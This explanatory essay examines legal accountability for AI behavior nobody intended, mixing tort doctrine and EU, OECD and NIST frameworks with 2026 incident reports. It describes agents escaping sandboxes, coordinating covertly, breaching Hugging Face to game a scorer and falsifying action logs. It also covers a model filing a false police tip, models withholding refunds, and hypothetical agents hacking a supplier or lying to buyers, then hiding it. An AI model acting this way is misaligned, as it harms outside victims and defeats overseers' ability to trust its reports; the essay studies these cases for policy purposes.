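# Accountability and liability for AI behavior that no human intended

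## What counts as AI behavior that no human intended

A large body of law and policy deals with who should answer for harm caused by an artificial intelligence system. Many cases are easy. A person who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent letters has committed fraud, and the use of a chatbot changes little. The difficult cases are those in which the system does something harmful that the developer (the company that trained it), the deployer (the person or organisation that put it to use) and the user neither asked for nor wanted. Lawyers and policymakers then turn to accountability and liability. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. A company can be accountable to a regulator for an accident without owing the victims compensation.

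Products have always done things that nobody wanted, as when brakes fail or boilers burst. Some AI systems, though, do harm while competently pursuing a goal their makers didn't intend.

### Training instead of programming

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If the program misbehaves, an investigator can in principle find the faulty line and the person who wrote it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) contrasts such a program with a modern AI model, which consists of a vast array of numbers called weights. The developer first sets the weights to more or less random values. A learning algorithm then feeds the model a fragment such as "The cat sat on a", compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. It repeats this over much of the text on the internet. Nobody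 chooses the final weights or can tell what the model will do simply by reading them.

A model trained only to predict words makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule (the "reward") grades the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the high grades. The developer chooses the reward but does not directly choose what the model learns from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward can be a poor stand-in for what the developer wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human graders that they were right, without making them right more often. Second, the model can draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to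 collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Before the move, an observer could not have told which of the two the agent was aiming for.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in a commercial product, in which the company's models began using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and in 76.2% of the datasets it later audited, the reward for that personality gave higher scores to answers with these creature words. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy setting, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and found the cause months later, after it had started training another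 model on data that contained goblins. The case is weak evidence about systems that pursue goals, because the habit was only a verbal tic. But it shows that a model can learn behavior its developer did not mean to reward, and that this behavior can spread beyond the setting that produced it.

A stray mention of a goblin does little harm. Unintended behavior can do more harm when it comes from AI agents, which are models that developers connect to tools such as a web browser, e-mail or a command line so that they can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

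### Four sources of harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides the risks of AI into misuse, mistakes, misalignment, and "structural" risks, which arise among many parties and which no change to a single person or system would have prevented. It groups risks by remedy, since engineers defend against a hostile user differently than against a hostile model. It has no separate category for human carelessness, which matters a great deal in court. For legal purposes, a slightly different set of four works better: human misuse, plain error, a careless decision by a developer or deployer, and misalignment.

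In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure. This does not count as unintended behavior because a human intended the result. The victim may still sue the developer over weak safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises one likely defense, which is that a user who "jailbreaks" a model, or tricks it into ignoring its restrictions, breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm.

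The most familiar kind of unintended behavior is plain error. *When your agent promises something that is not true* (Vonk, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a discount after his flight, although the airline had no such policy. The airline argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost.

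A careless decision can do harm even when the system works perfectly. For example, an employee might point a file-cleaning agent at the wrong folder without checking, and the agent would delete exactly what the employee specified.

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims other than those its developers intended. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model whose confident answers stand up to scrutiny from human overseers, although the model knows they are wrong. One way to tell misalignment from error is to ask whether better information would have corrected the answer. If the Air Canada chatbot had been given the right policy, it would presumably have quoted it. The model in the DeepMind example already has the right answer and gives the wrong one anyway. This test is only rough, because Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. They include a model with an "instinctive" bias from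 training, and even one that training has taught to believe that some harmful action is good. From outside, a bias of that kind can look just like a mistake.

The four can also overlap, and carelessness and misalignment do so especially easily. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a token for the company's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Brinsa objects that calling an agent "rogue" does not explain how it acquired the power to do damage. That is fair, since somebody had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. But the exposed token does not explain why the agent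 used it when nobody had asked it to. The agent may simply have misjudged what the volume held, so the case is not a pure one, but using a credential it happened to find looks like more than a factual mistake. The same mixture appears in a July 2026 incident recounted by the law firm HSF Kramer, in which OpenAI switched off some safety filters for a test and its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

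### The legal vocabulary

Criminal and civil law deal with the same event separately. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and a conviction can lead to a fine or prison. Serious offences generally require a guilty state of mind. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for instance, a person who breaks into a computer commits an offence only if they intend to get access and know that it is unauthorised. HSF Kramer point out that it is untested how this requirement applies to the operator of an autonomous agent. In a civil case the injured party sues, usually for money, and normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the injured party has to sue the people or companies connected to it.

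Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC*, an opinion column of October 2026, that US consumer-protection liability extends to what a company's autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not.

Tort is the part of civil law that deals with wrongs other than broken contracts, such as car crashes and botched operations. Negligence, the typical claim, has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. For example, a garage that fits brakes owes a duty of care to the driver and to other people on the road, and it breaches that duty if it does the work badly. If the brakes then fail and cause a collision that breaks somebody's leg, the injury is the damage. Strict liability doesn't require a breach, so the defendant is liable however careful it was.

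When AI causes physical injury, a duty of care is fairly easy to establish. It is harder to establish for purely economic or emotional harm, because US negligence law, Ramakrishnan explains, imposes a duty to guard against such harm only in narrow circumstances. Causation is harder still. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and it must also have been a foreseeable result of it, which American lawyers call "proximate cause". *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that language models strain this requirement, since a developer cannot predict which particular falsehood a model will produce and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take. If neither can foresee the mechanism, the paper contends, proximate cause becomes a fiction that courts apply in hindsight. However, courts often require only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, and everyone can now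 foresee that agents will sometimes do damage. *Acting with AI* grants that this helps to establish a duty. It does not help much in dividing fault among a developer, a deployer and a user who each contributed to the harm.

Lawyers also distinguish rules by when they apply. An ex ante rule applies before any harm occurs. The EU's AI Act consists mostly of such rules. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), it gives providers (roughly, developers) of "high-risk" systems duties of risk assessment, data governance and human oversight, and places further duties on deployers. EU lawmakers have since deferred some of the high-risk duties. Since August 2026 the Act has also required companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, whether or not any harm follows. An ex post rule applies after harm occurs, as in a tort suit, the standard example. The distinction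 is less sharp in practice, because a company that expects to lose a lawsuit may take precautions years in advance.

### The careful developer and two contrasts

In real incidents, someone can nearly always point to a person who could have done better. The careful-developer case is a thought experiment that rules out this possibility.

A company trains a general-purpose model that can work as an agent. Before release, it runs every kind of test that researchers have published or competitors use. It hires outsiders to attack the model, gives independent evaluators access, audits the rewards used in training, searches the model's internals for signs of hidden aims, and releases the model to a few customers first. It fixes every fault it finds, but none of the tests reveals anything like what happens later. After release, it monitors the model with the best available tools.

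The company knows, as does everyone in the field at the time, that trained models sometimes acquire aims that nobody gave them and that tests do not always detect these aims. It warns its customers of this general risk. Nobody inside or outside the company knows of the particular aim this model has acquired, or of any further test or safeguard that would have exposed or blocked it.

A hospital group deploys the model to deal with faults in its computer systems and follows the developer's instructions exactly. In every training exercise and test, the number of open fault reports fell to zero when the model repaired the faults. The model has come to pursue zero open reports, although that number was never part of any reward. One night a supplier's machine, which handles drug orders for several hospitals, keeps generating fault reports. The instructions forbid the model to touch the supplier's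 machines, but it breaks into the supplier's network and switches the machine off. The reports stop, and the model's morning summary omits this step. Patients at a hospital that has no connection to the model miss their medicines, and several suffer lasting injury.

The victims in this case suffer bodily injury and have no contract with anyone involved, so disputes about purely financial loss do not arise. The model acts against an explicit instruction and omits this from its summary, which makes simple error an implausible explanation. People could have foreseen the general danger but not this particular event.

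The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reason to think the case is realistic. It says that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from actual use. A United Nations scientific panel wrote in its preliminary report, as quoted by Rudaw, "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions." A sceptic could answer that a developer who knew this was careless to release the model at all. The case assumes only that the release was normal by the standards of the day. Those standards may not be high enough, and liability rules might be able to influence them.

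In a variation on this case, the developer has learned from another customer that the model sometimes interferes with machines outside its remit, and it writes to every deployer with instructions to cut the agent's access to outside networks. The hospital group reads the letter and does nothing, because the change would take its staff a week. The model does what it did before, with the same result. The model in this warned-deployer case is just as misaligned, but people could have prevented the injuries with a week's work. The hospital group's conduct is not far-fetched, since according to the same safety report, deployers may face pressure to cut back on safeguards such as limited permissions when these require money or time.

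The other contrast adapts an example from Ramakrishnan. A car dealer deploys an agent to sell used cars by chat and tells it to be honest. A buyer asks whether a car has ever been in an accident. The agent has access to a record that lists a crash, but it replies that the car has a clean history, and the buyer overpays by $4,000. A human salesman who did this would have committed fraud, but nobody at the dealership or the developer wanted the lie or knew about it. The buyer has lost only money. In Ramakrishnan's version, the developer was negligent, yet existing US negligence doctrine would still give the buyer no remedy.

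Simulations have produced behavior fairly close to this. The testing company Andon Labs has models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores them on the money they end up with. Slides from the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair show Claude Opus 4.6 weighing whether to send a $3.50 refund it had already promised a customer. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 across six runs of a competitive version, and in one run reasoned that ignoring refund e-mails would save money because there was no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid out $655 and still won. Andon Labs designed the setting to create such temptations, so the results are weak evidence of how often a deployed sales agent would cheat a customer, but they make it hard to dismiss the car dealer's agent as unrealistic.

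The cases raise two questions about any rule of accountability or liability. The first is whether assigning responsibility after the fact helps stop systems from acting against their developers' wishes. A judgment against the careful developer would pay for the patients' treatment, which is worthwhile, but it is less clear what the company should do differently next time, since it had already done everything anyone knew how to do. The second is whether the rule assumes that every deviation comes from a human lapse rather than from what the system was pursuing. That assumption does little harm in the case of the warned deployer, who did lapse. In the careful developer's case, an investigator who makes it will either blame someone for a lapse that did not occur or find none and close the file, leaving the same model in use at other hospitals.

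## Recorded cases, and how far developers' care prevents them

None of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 is a pure example of the careful-developer case. In most of them, it is easy to identify something people could have done differently. But the companies have also published enough about what their models did and how they reasoned to allow an estimate of how much of the behavior better precautions would have prevented. The largest and best-documented incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026.

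### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and bring back a short string of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant the agents to have no contact with one another. Most of the trouble came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to persist and collaborate. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

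According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Some were impossible because the flaw that the agent had to exploit did not allow a break-in. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They worked out how to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software, and on July 8 they used a weakness in that service to reach the internet. On July 10 an agent found 14 login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them for the others. Between July 11 and July 13, agents combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's own systems. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counts 41 servers on which agents ran their own code. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and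 some internal data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. On July 19 OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own network. That break-in had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On July 20 the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this on July 21.

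So OpenAI learned that its models were responsible nine days after the break-in began and four days after the victim made it public. A victim cannot sue a developer that nobody has identified, so delays like this one can also weaken deterrence.

OpenAI had run the agents without several protections that its customers get: classifiers that block high-risk hacking, the standing instructions it gives its commercial models, and an automated reviewer that checks what an agent is about to do. The company wanted to measure the most its models could do, and these protections would have lowered the scores. OpenAI also has programs that read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts and alert staff to anything suspicious. It used them on many training runs but not on these evaluations. A monitor that only reads and raises an alarm need not affect a score, so the same reason doesn't obviously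 explain this omission.

Staff also missed warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 an alert led responders to agents doing the same during an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' activity brought down the software service. After finding that agents had taken control of it, OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the evaluations on July 7. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or realize how much the agents were communicating.

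### What the agents were after

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

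Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the models broke in to get the test solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read about ExploitGym's scoring and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI had never installed that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening, and the attack did not improve their scores.

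The rough test for misalignment is whether better information would have corrected the behavior. If the agents had known how the scorer really worked, they would probably have left Hugging Face alone, but they would still have cheated. Not all of them misunderstood what they were allowed to do. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", but then added that it still needed a solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took for permission. Some agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and declined to join.

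The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the examples they saw were small, but a court would normally rely on such records to find out what happened.

The investigation's independence was limited. OpenAI could redact anything it had not already made public, although the investigators say that no undisclosed redaction affected their conclusions. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions. Their remit excluded OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

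People disagreed from the start about whom to blame. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argues that talk of a rogue AI deflects some of the blame from the company. He points out that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the model followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University suggests instead that nobody told the model to do this. He says that, on the evidence so far, the agent carried out the hack "all by itself".

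Cools is right about the safeguards, but the claim that the model was following instructions is harder to accept. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into test software, and several of them noted that Hugging Face was outside the task. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, which bears on whether hacking law applies to the incident.

### The disclosures that followed

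Other developers soon published similar cases, several of which began with a mistake in setting up a test. Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Irregular, a testing company that Meta had hired, accidentally gave a Meta model internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks a real company while believing the company is simulated has made something closer to a mistake, at least for as long as it holds that belief.

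The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a case that is harder to excuse in this way. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. One agent invented online identities and used them to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

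Anthropic's search for incidents illustrates how much a developer can overlook. The company first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the agent found three of the four cases. The fourth dated from January, and Anthropic had held the evidence for seven months before coming across it in August while collecting material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious.

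The disclosures in September concerned public websites. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had visited two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and used Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no sign that they had obtained any non-public information. The research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a crude hack, which failed, on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. It also found unauthorised activity on other government sites, some of which it could not clearly trace to any company. Fortune (2026) described how OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as a message board, much as the agents in July had used an internal service.

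Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's commercial models, filled in a police tip form as a witness on July 18. The model was doing an exercise in which it had to think up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to remember "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

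The tip went to spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts that Anthropic discovered the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

An investigator looking for a human lapse would find one in Anthropic's instructions, which told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. Yet few people writing instructions for a tester would think to add that it must not invent evidence in a murder case. It isn't clear what the model was pursuing, if anything. It may have treated the page as practice material, which would make this an error and not a sign of a hidden aim. Even an error could still have harmed anyone the police questioned if they had believed the tip. Anthropic has since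 switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

We can't estimate from these cases how often models misbehave. Nearly all of them come from tests, often with safeguards off, and from organisations that looked for misbehaviour and published what they found. A company that never searched its logs would have nothing to report. By the time of The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results, but nobody knows how many runs produced them. Measuring a rate requires giving models a fixed set of tasks and counting how often they misbehave.

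### Whether care changes the rate

Running the same model with and without precautions is the clearest test of whether they work. After the July incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding computer systems while it works on ExploitGym. With the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimated that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. It made both estimates after it knew what to look for, and it has an interest in showing that its commercial setup is safe. Even a reduction several times smaller would still be large. OpenAI could probably have prevented most of what happened in July with tools it already had.

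*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) made a similar comparison across 22 models, using 23 hacking exercises and three versions of the instructions. With no rule against cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. The strictest version, which listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the figure to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and in four models the instructions increased cheating. In the cheating that remained, models searched the web for answers less and probed the systems around the test more, which is roughly how the incident at OpenAI began.

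Instructions are among the cheapest precautions. Training costs more, and the best evidence on it compares one developer's models with another's. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating test consists of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, achieves the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

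Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the results, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

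The nearly eightyfold difference in cheating rates on the same tasks is hard to explain unless developers' choices matter. If capable agents cheated regardless of who trained them, the rates should be much closer together, and two companies would be unlikely to take the first seven places. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily have trained on them. The result weakens the excuse that cheating is inherent in the technology, at least for a developer whose model cheats in half its runs while competitors' models rarely do.

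But the rates do not measure care directly. Google made both the model at 8.0% and the model at 62.8%. It may have taken more care with the newer one, but the two also differ in other ways, including capability. A model that can do a task honestly has less need to cheat, so a low rate may partly reflect skill. It might also reflect luck with the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model could behave better in Gray Swan's scenarios than in an office.

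OpenAI's recent history is consistent with the view that developers' care helps prevent such cases, but doesn't prove it. After July the company said it was expanding training that rewards a model for reporting that a task is broken or impossible, instead of only for completing it. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test, but measuring how much the extra work helped would require GPT-6.1's rate on the same scenarios.

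Withholding a model from release is about the strongest precaution a developer can take, and it completely protects customers from that model. It protects outsiders less if the developer keeps using the model internally. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for customers.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October 2026, is a reason not to give precautions too much credit. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review concerned catastrophes, so its conclusion doesn't carry over directly to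 smaller harms such as a deleted database. But a developer's clean record may be partly due to the limits of its models, and that protection will weaken as the models improve.

### Why a low rate is not zero

Every model in Gray Swan's test cheated at least some of the time. At a rate of 0.8%, a million runs would contain 8,000 instances of cheating. Gray Swan chose scenarios that give an agent the opportunity to cheat, so the rate in everyday work is presumably lower, and most cheating harms nobody outside the company. But even a much lower rate would produce many incidents, because companies run agents in enormous numbers. If a developer makes its agents a hundred times safer and then runs a hundred times as many, it can expect about as many incidents as before.

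An average can also hide a high rate in a single scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a mean rate of 0.8% over the 25 scenarios. A business whose work resembled that one scenario would face a rate of 20%.

The July incident adds a further difficulty because a single agent can start something that hundreds of others join. The agents' main message board began with one agent asking for help. In such cases, the risk depends on the chance that at least one agent takes the first step. If each of *N* agents does so independently with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs 20,000 agents and each has a one in 100 chance of taking the step. At least one is then practically certain to take it. If precautions cut each agent's probability to one in 10,000, the chance that at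 least one takes the step is still about 86%. A further hundredfold cut, to one in a million, lowers it to about 2%. A precaution can therefore greatly reduce the risk from each agent but do little to reduce the risk from the whole group until further precautions are added.

The failures that remain also tend to be the hardest to find. Developers fix the problems they find in testing, so whatever is left has got past the tests. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes such a case, involving another internal OpenAI model, built to work on long tasks. OpenAI had found nothing in testing to prevent a limited, monitored rollout to its own staff, but during that rollout the model took actions that its users had not authorised. OpenAI paused it, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access. This was careful, and it worked because people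 were watching while the stakes were low. However, the new tests could be based only on failures that someone had already noticed.

Unintended behavior may become harder to notice. The monitoring that OpenAI says would have caught the July attack depends on models writing out reasoning that reveals what they are doing. Fortune reported that when OpenAI introduced its Astra model in September, the company's own researchers and outside safety experts warned that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

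## Accountability principles and the parties they name

After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, almost everybody wants accountability, but they mean different things by it. Some want a full explanation, while others want a fine or compensation for the victims. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 paper on the European Union, calls accountability "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against" and proposes a narrower definition, which researchers have since applied to AI.

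### What makes someone accountable

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament or even a journalist, and the consequences can range from a fine to bad publicity. The actor must have something to gain or lose from the verdict, but the forum does not have to punish anyone.

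Transparency alone falls short of accountability, because a company can publish information that nobody is responsible for scrutinising. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident is an example of this. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues came closer, because they examined evidence inside the company and published their own judgment, which would have hurt OpenAI's reputation if it had been damning. But the warnings that OpenAI's staff had missed were outside the investigators' remit, so they could not hold the company to account for them.

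Liability also doesn't guarantee accountability, since a company that settles a lawsuit often pays the victim without explaining anything. Responsibility is a looser word than either. The OECD explains in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* that people use it for a causal link between an actor and an outcome as well as for moral expectations. In the careful-developer case, the model is causally responsible for the patients' injuries, but whether anyone is morally to blame is a separate question.

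AI makes Bovens's definition harder to apply, because an actor can be expected to explain only its own conduct. The careful developer could describe every test it ran and every fault it fixed, but it might not know why the model broke into the supplier's network, which the patients would also want explained. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that reliable information about how and why an AI reached a decision is not available, because the AI's own explanation may be false. That seems too pessimistic, since Wijk and colleagues used the agents' messages and written reasoning to work out why they had attacked Hugging Face. But agents had falsified some of the records, so a forum would have to treat a model's account of itself much as a court treats testimony from an unreliable witness.

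Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. It can still prevent harm because, as Bovens points out, people who expect to answer for their conduct often change it in advance. In the warned-deployer case, a hospital manager who expected to explain to an inquiry why the developer's letter went unanswered might well have set aside the week of staff time. The careful developer had no comparable step to take, other than withholding the model.

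### Who answers under the OECD, NIST and EU frameworks

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 and last revised it in 2024. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under Principle 1.5, "AI actors" should be accountable for "the proper functioning of AI systems", based on their roles and the context and "consistent with the state of the art". An AI actor is anyone with an active role in a system's life cycle, including an organisation that only operates it. Under the same principle, AI actors should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that others can analyse what the system did, and manage risks throughout the system's life.

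The OECD principle makes everyone in the value chain accountable for something, but leaves open how much each party has to answer for, to whom, and with what consequences. It also refers to the state of the art, and the careful developer by assumption did everything the state of the art allowed. On a natural reading, that developer has complied in full, although its model injured people. The OECD addresses "undesired behaviour" under a separate principle on robustness, which recommends mechanisms to override, repair or safely retire a system that shows it. That is sensible engineering advice, but it has little bearing on who should answer when the mechanisms fail.

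The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. One part of it, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), states that "Accountability presupposes transparency" and lists "accountable and transparent" among the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, along with "safe" and "privacy-enhanced". It suggests that developers and deployers consider adjusting their accountability practices when life or liberty is at stake, but it does not identify whom they must answer to. NIST is now revising the framework. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which would change who is accountable.

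Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, are wary of listing accountability among a system's qualities. They argue that this tends to reduce accountability to technical functions, when the organisations behind the system should answer for it. NIST partly avoids this criticism because it adds that accountability also concerns an organisation's internal processes.

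The EU's AI Act is law, and it comes much closer to Bovens's definition. Regulators can demand documents from a company and, for most breaches, fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act gives victims no right to compensation and leaves damages to other laws.

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. In the careful-developer case, the AI company is the provider and the hospital group is the deployer. Reed and colleagues instead follow industry usage, where a "deployer" is a company that adapts a model for others and the hospital group would be a "user".

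Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties for high-risk systems, which EU lawmakers have deferred along with others. According to Reed and colleagues, a deployer must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, check the quality of the input data, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. They observe that most of these are duties of care. A deployer guarantees that it has a monitoring system, not that nobody will get hurt. An agent that repairs a hospital's computers may not count as high-risk. If its underlying model were powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the model's developer would still have to assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents.

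Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on one, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the hospital group used the same general-purpose model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, it would become the provider, because emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It would then have a provider's duties for a model it had not trained. The original developer would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to give the hospital group information and reasonable technical access unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

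Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft of this rule because they expected it to make organisations several steps away from the training answer for how a model was trained and tested, while the company that trained it would face no obligations. They warned that the organisations held responsible might simply pretend to comply. The duty to cooperate and the final Act's documentation duties for developers of general-purpose models answer part of this objection. Reed and colleagues doubt that the documentation will help much, since a developer cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. In the careful-developer case, even perfect documentation would not include the aim the model had acquired, because nobody knew of it.

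### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, an outsider may be unable to tell which of them should answer for it. Scholars call this the problem of many hands. Bovens writes that an organisation's conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and he describes four ways to deal with the problem. A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, its head on everyone's behalf, any member for the whole, or each person for their own part. Judging each person separately is the fairest way to assign blame, but it requires a detailed inquiry into who did what. Courts often avoid that inquiry by holding the organisation to account.

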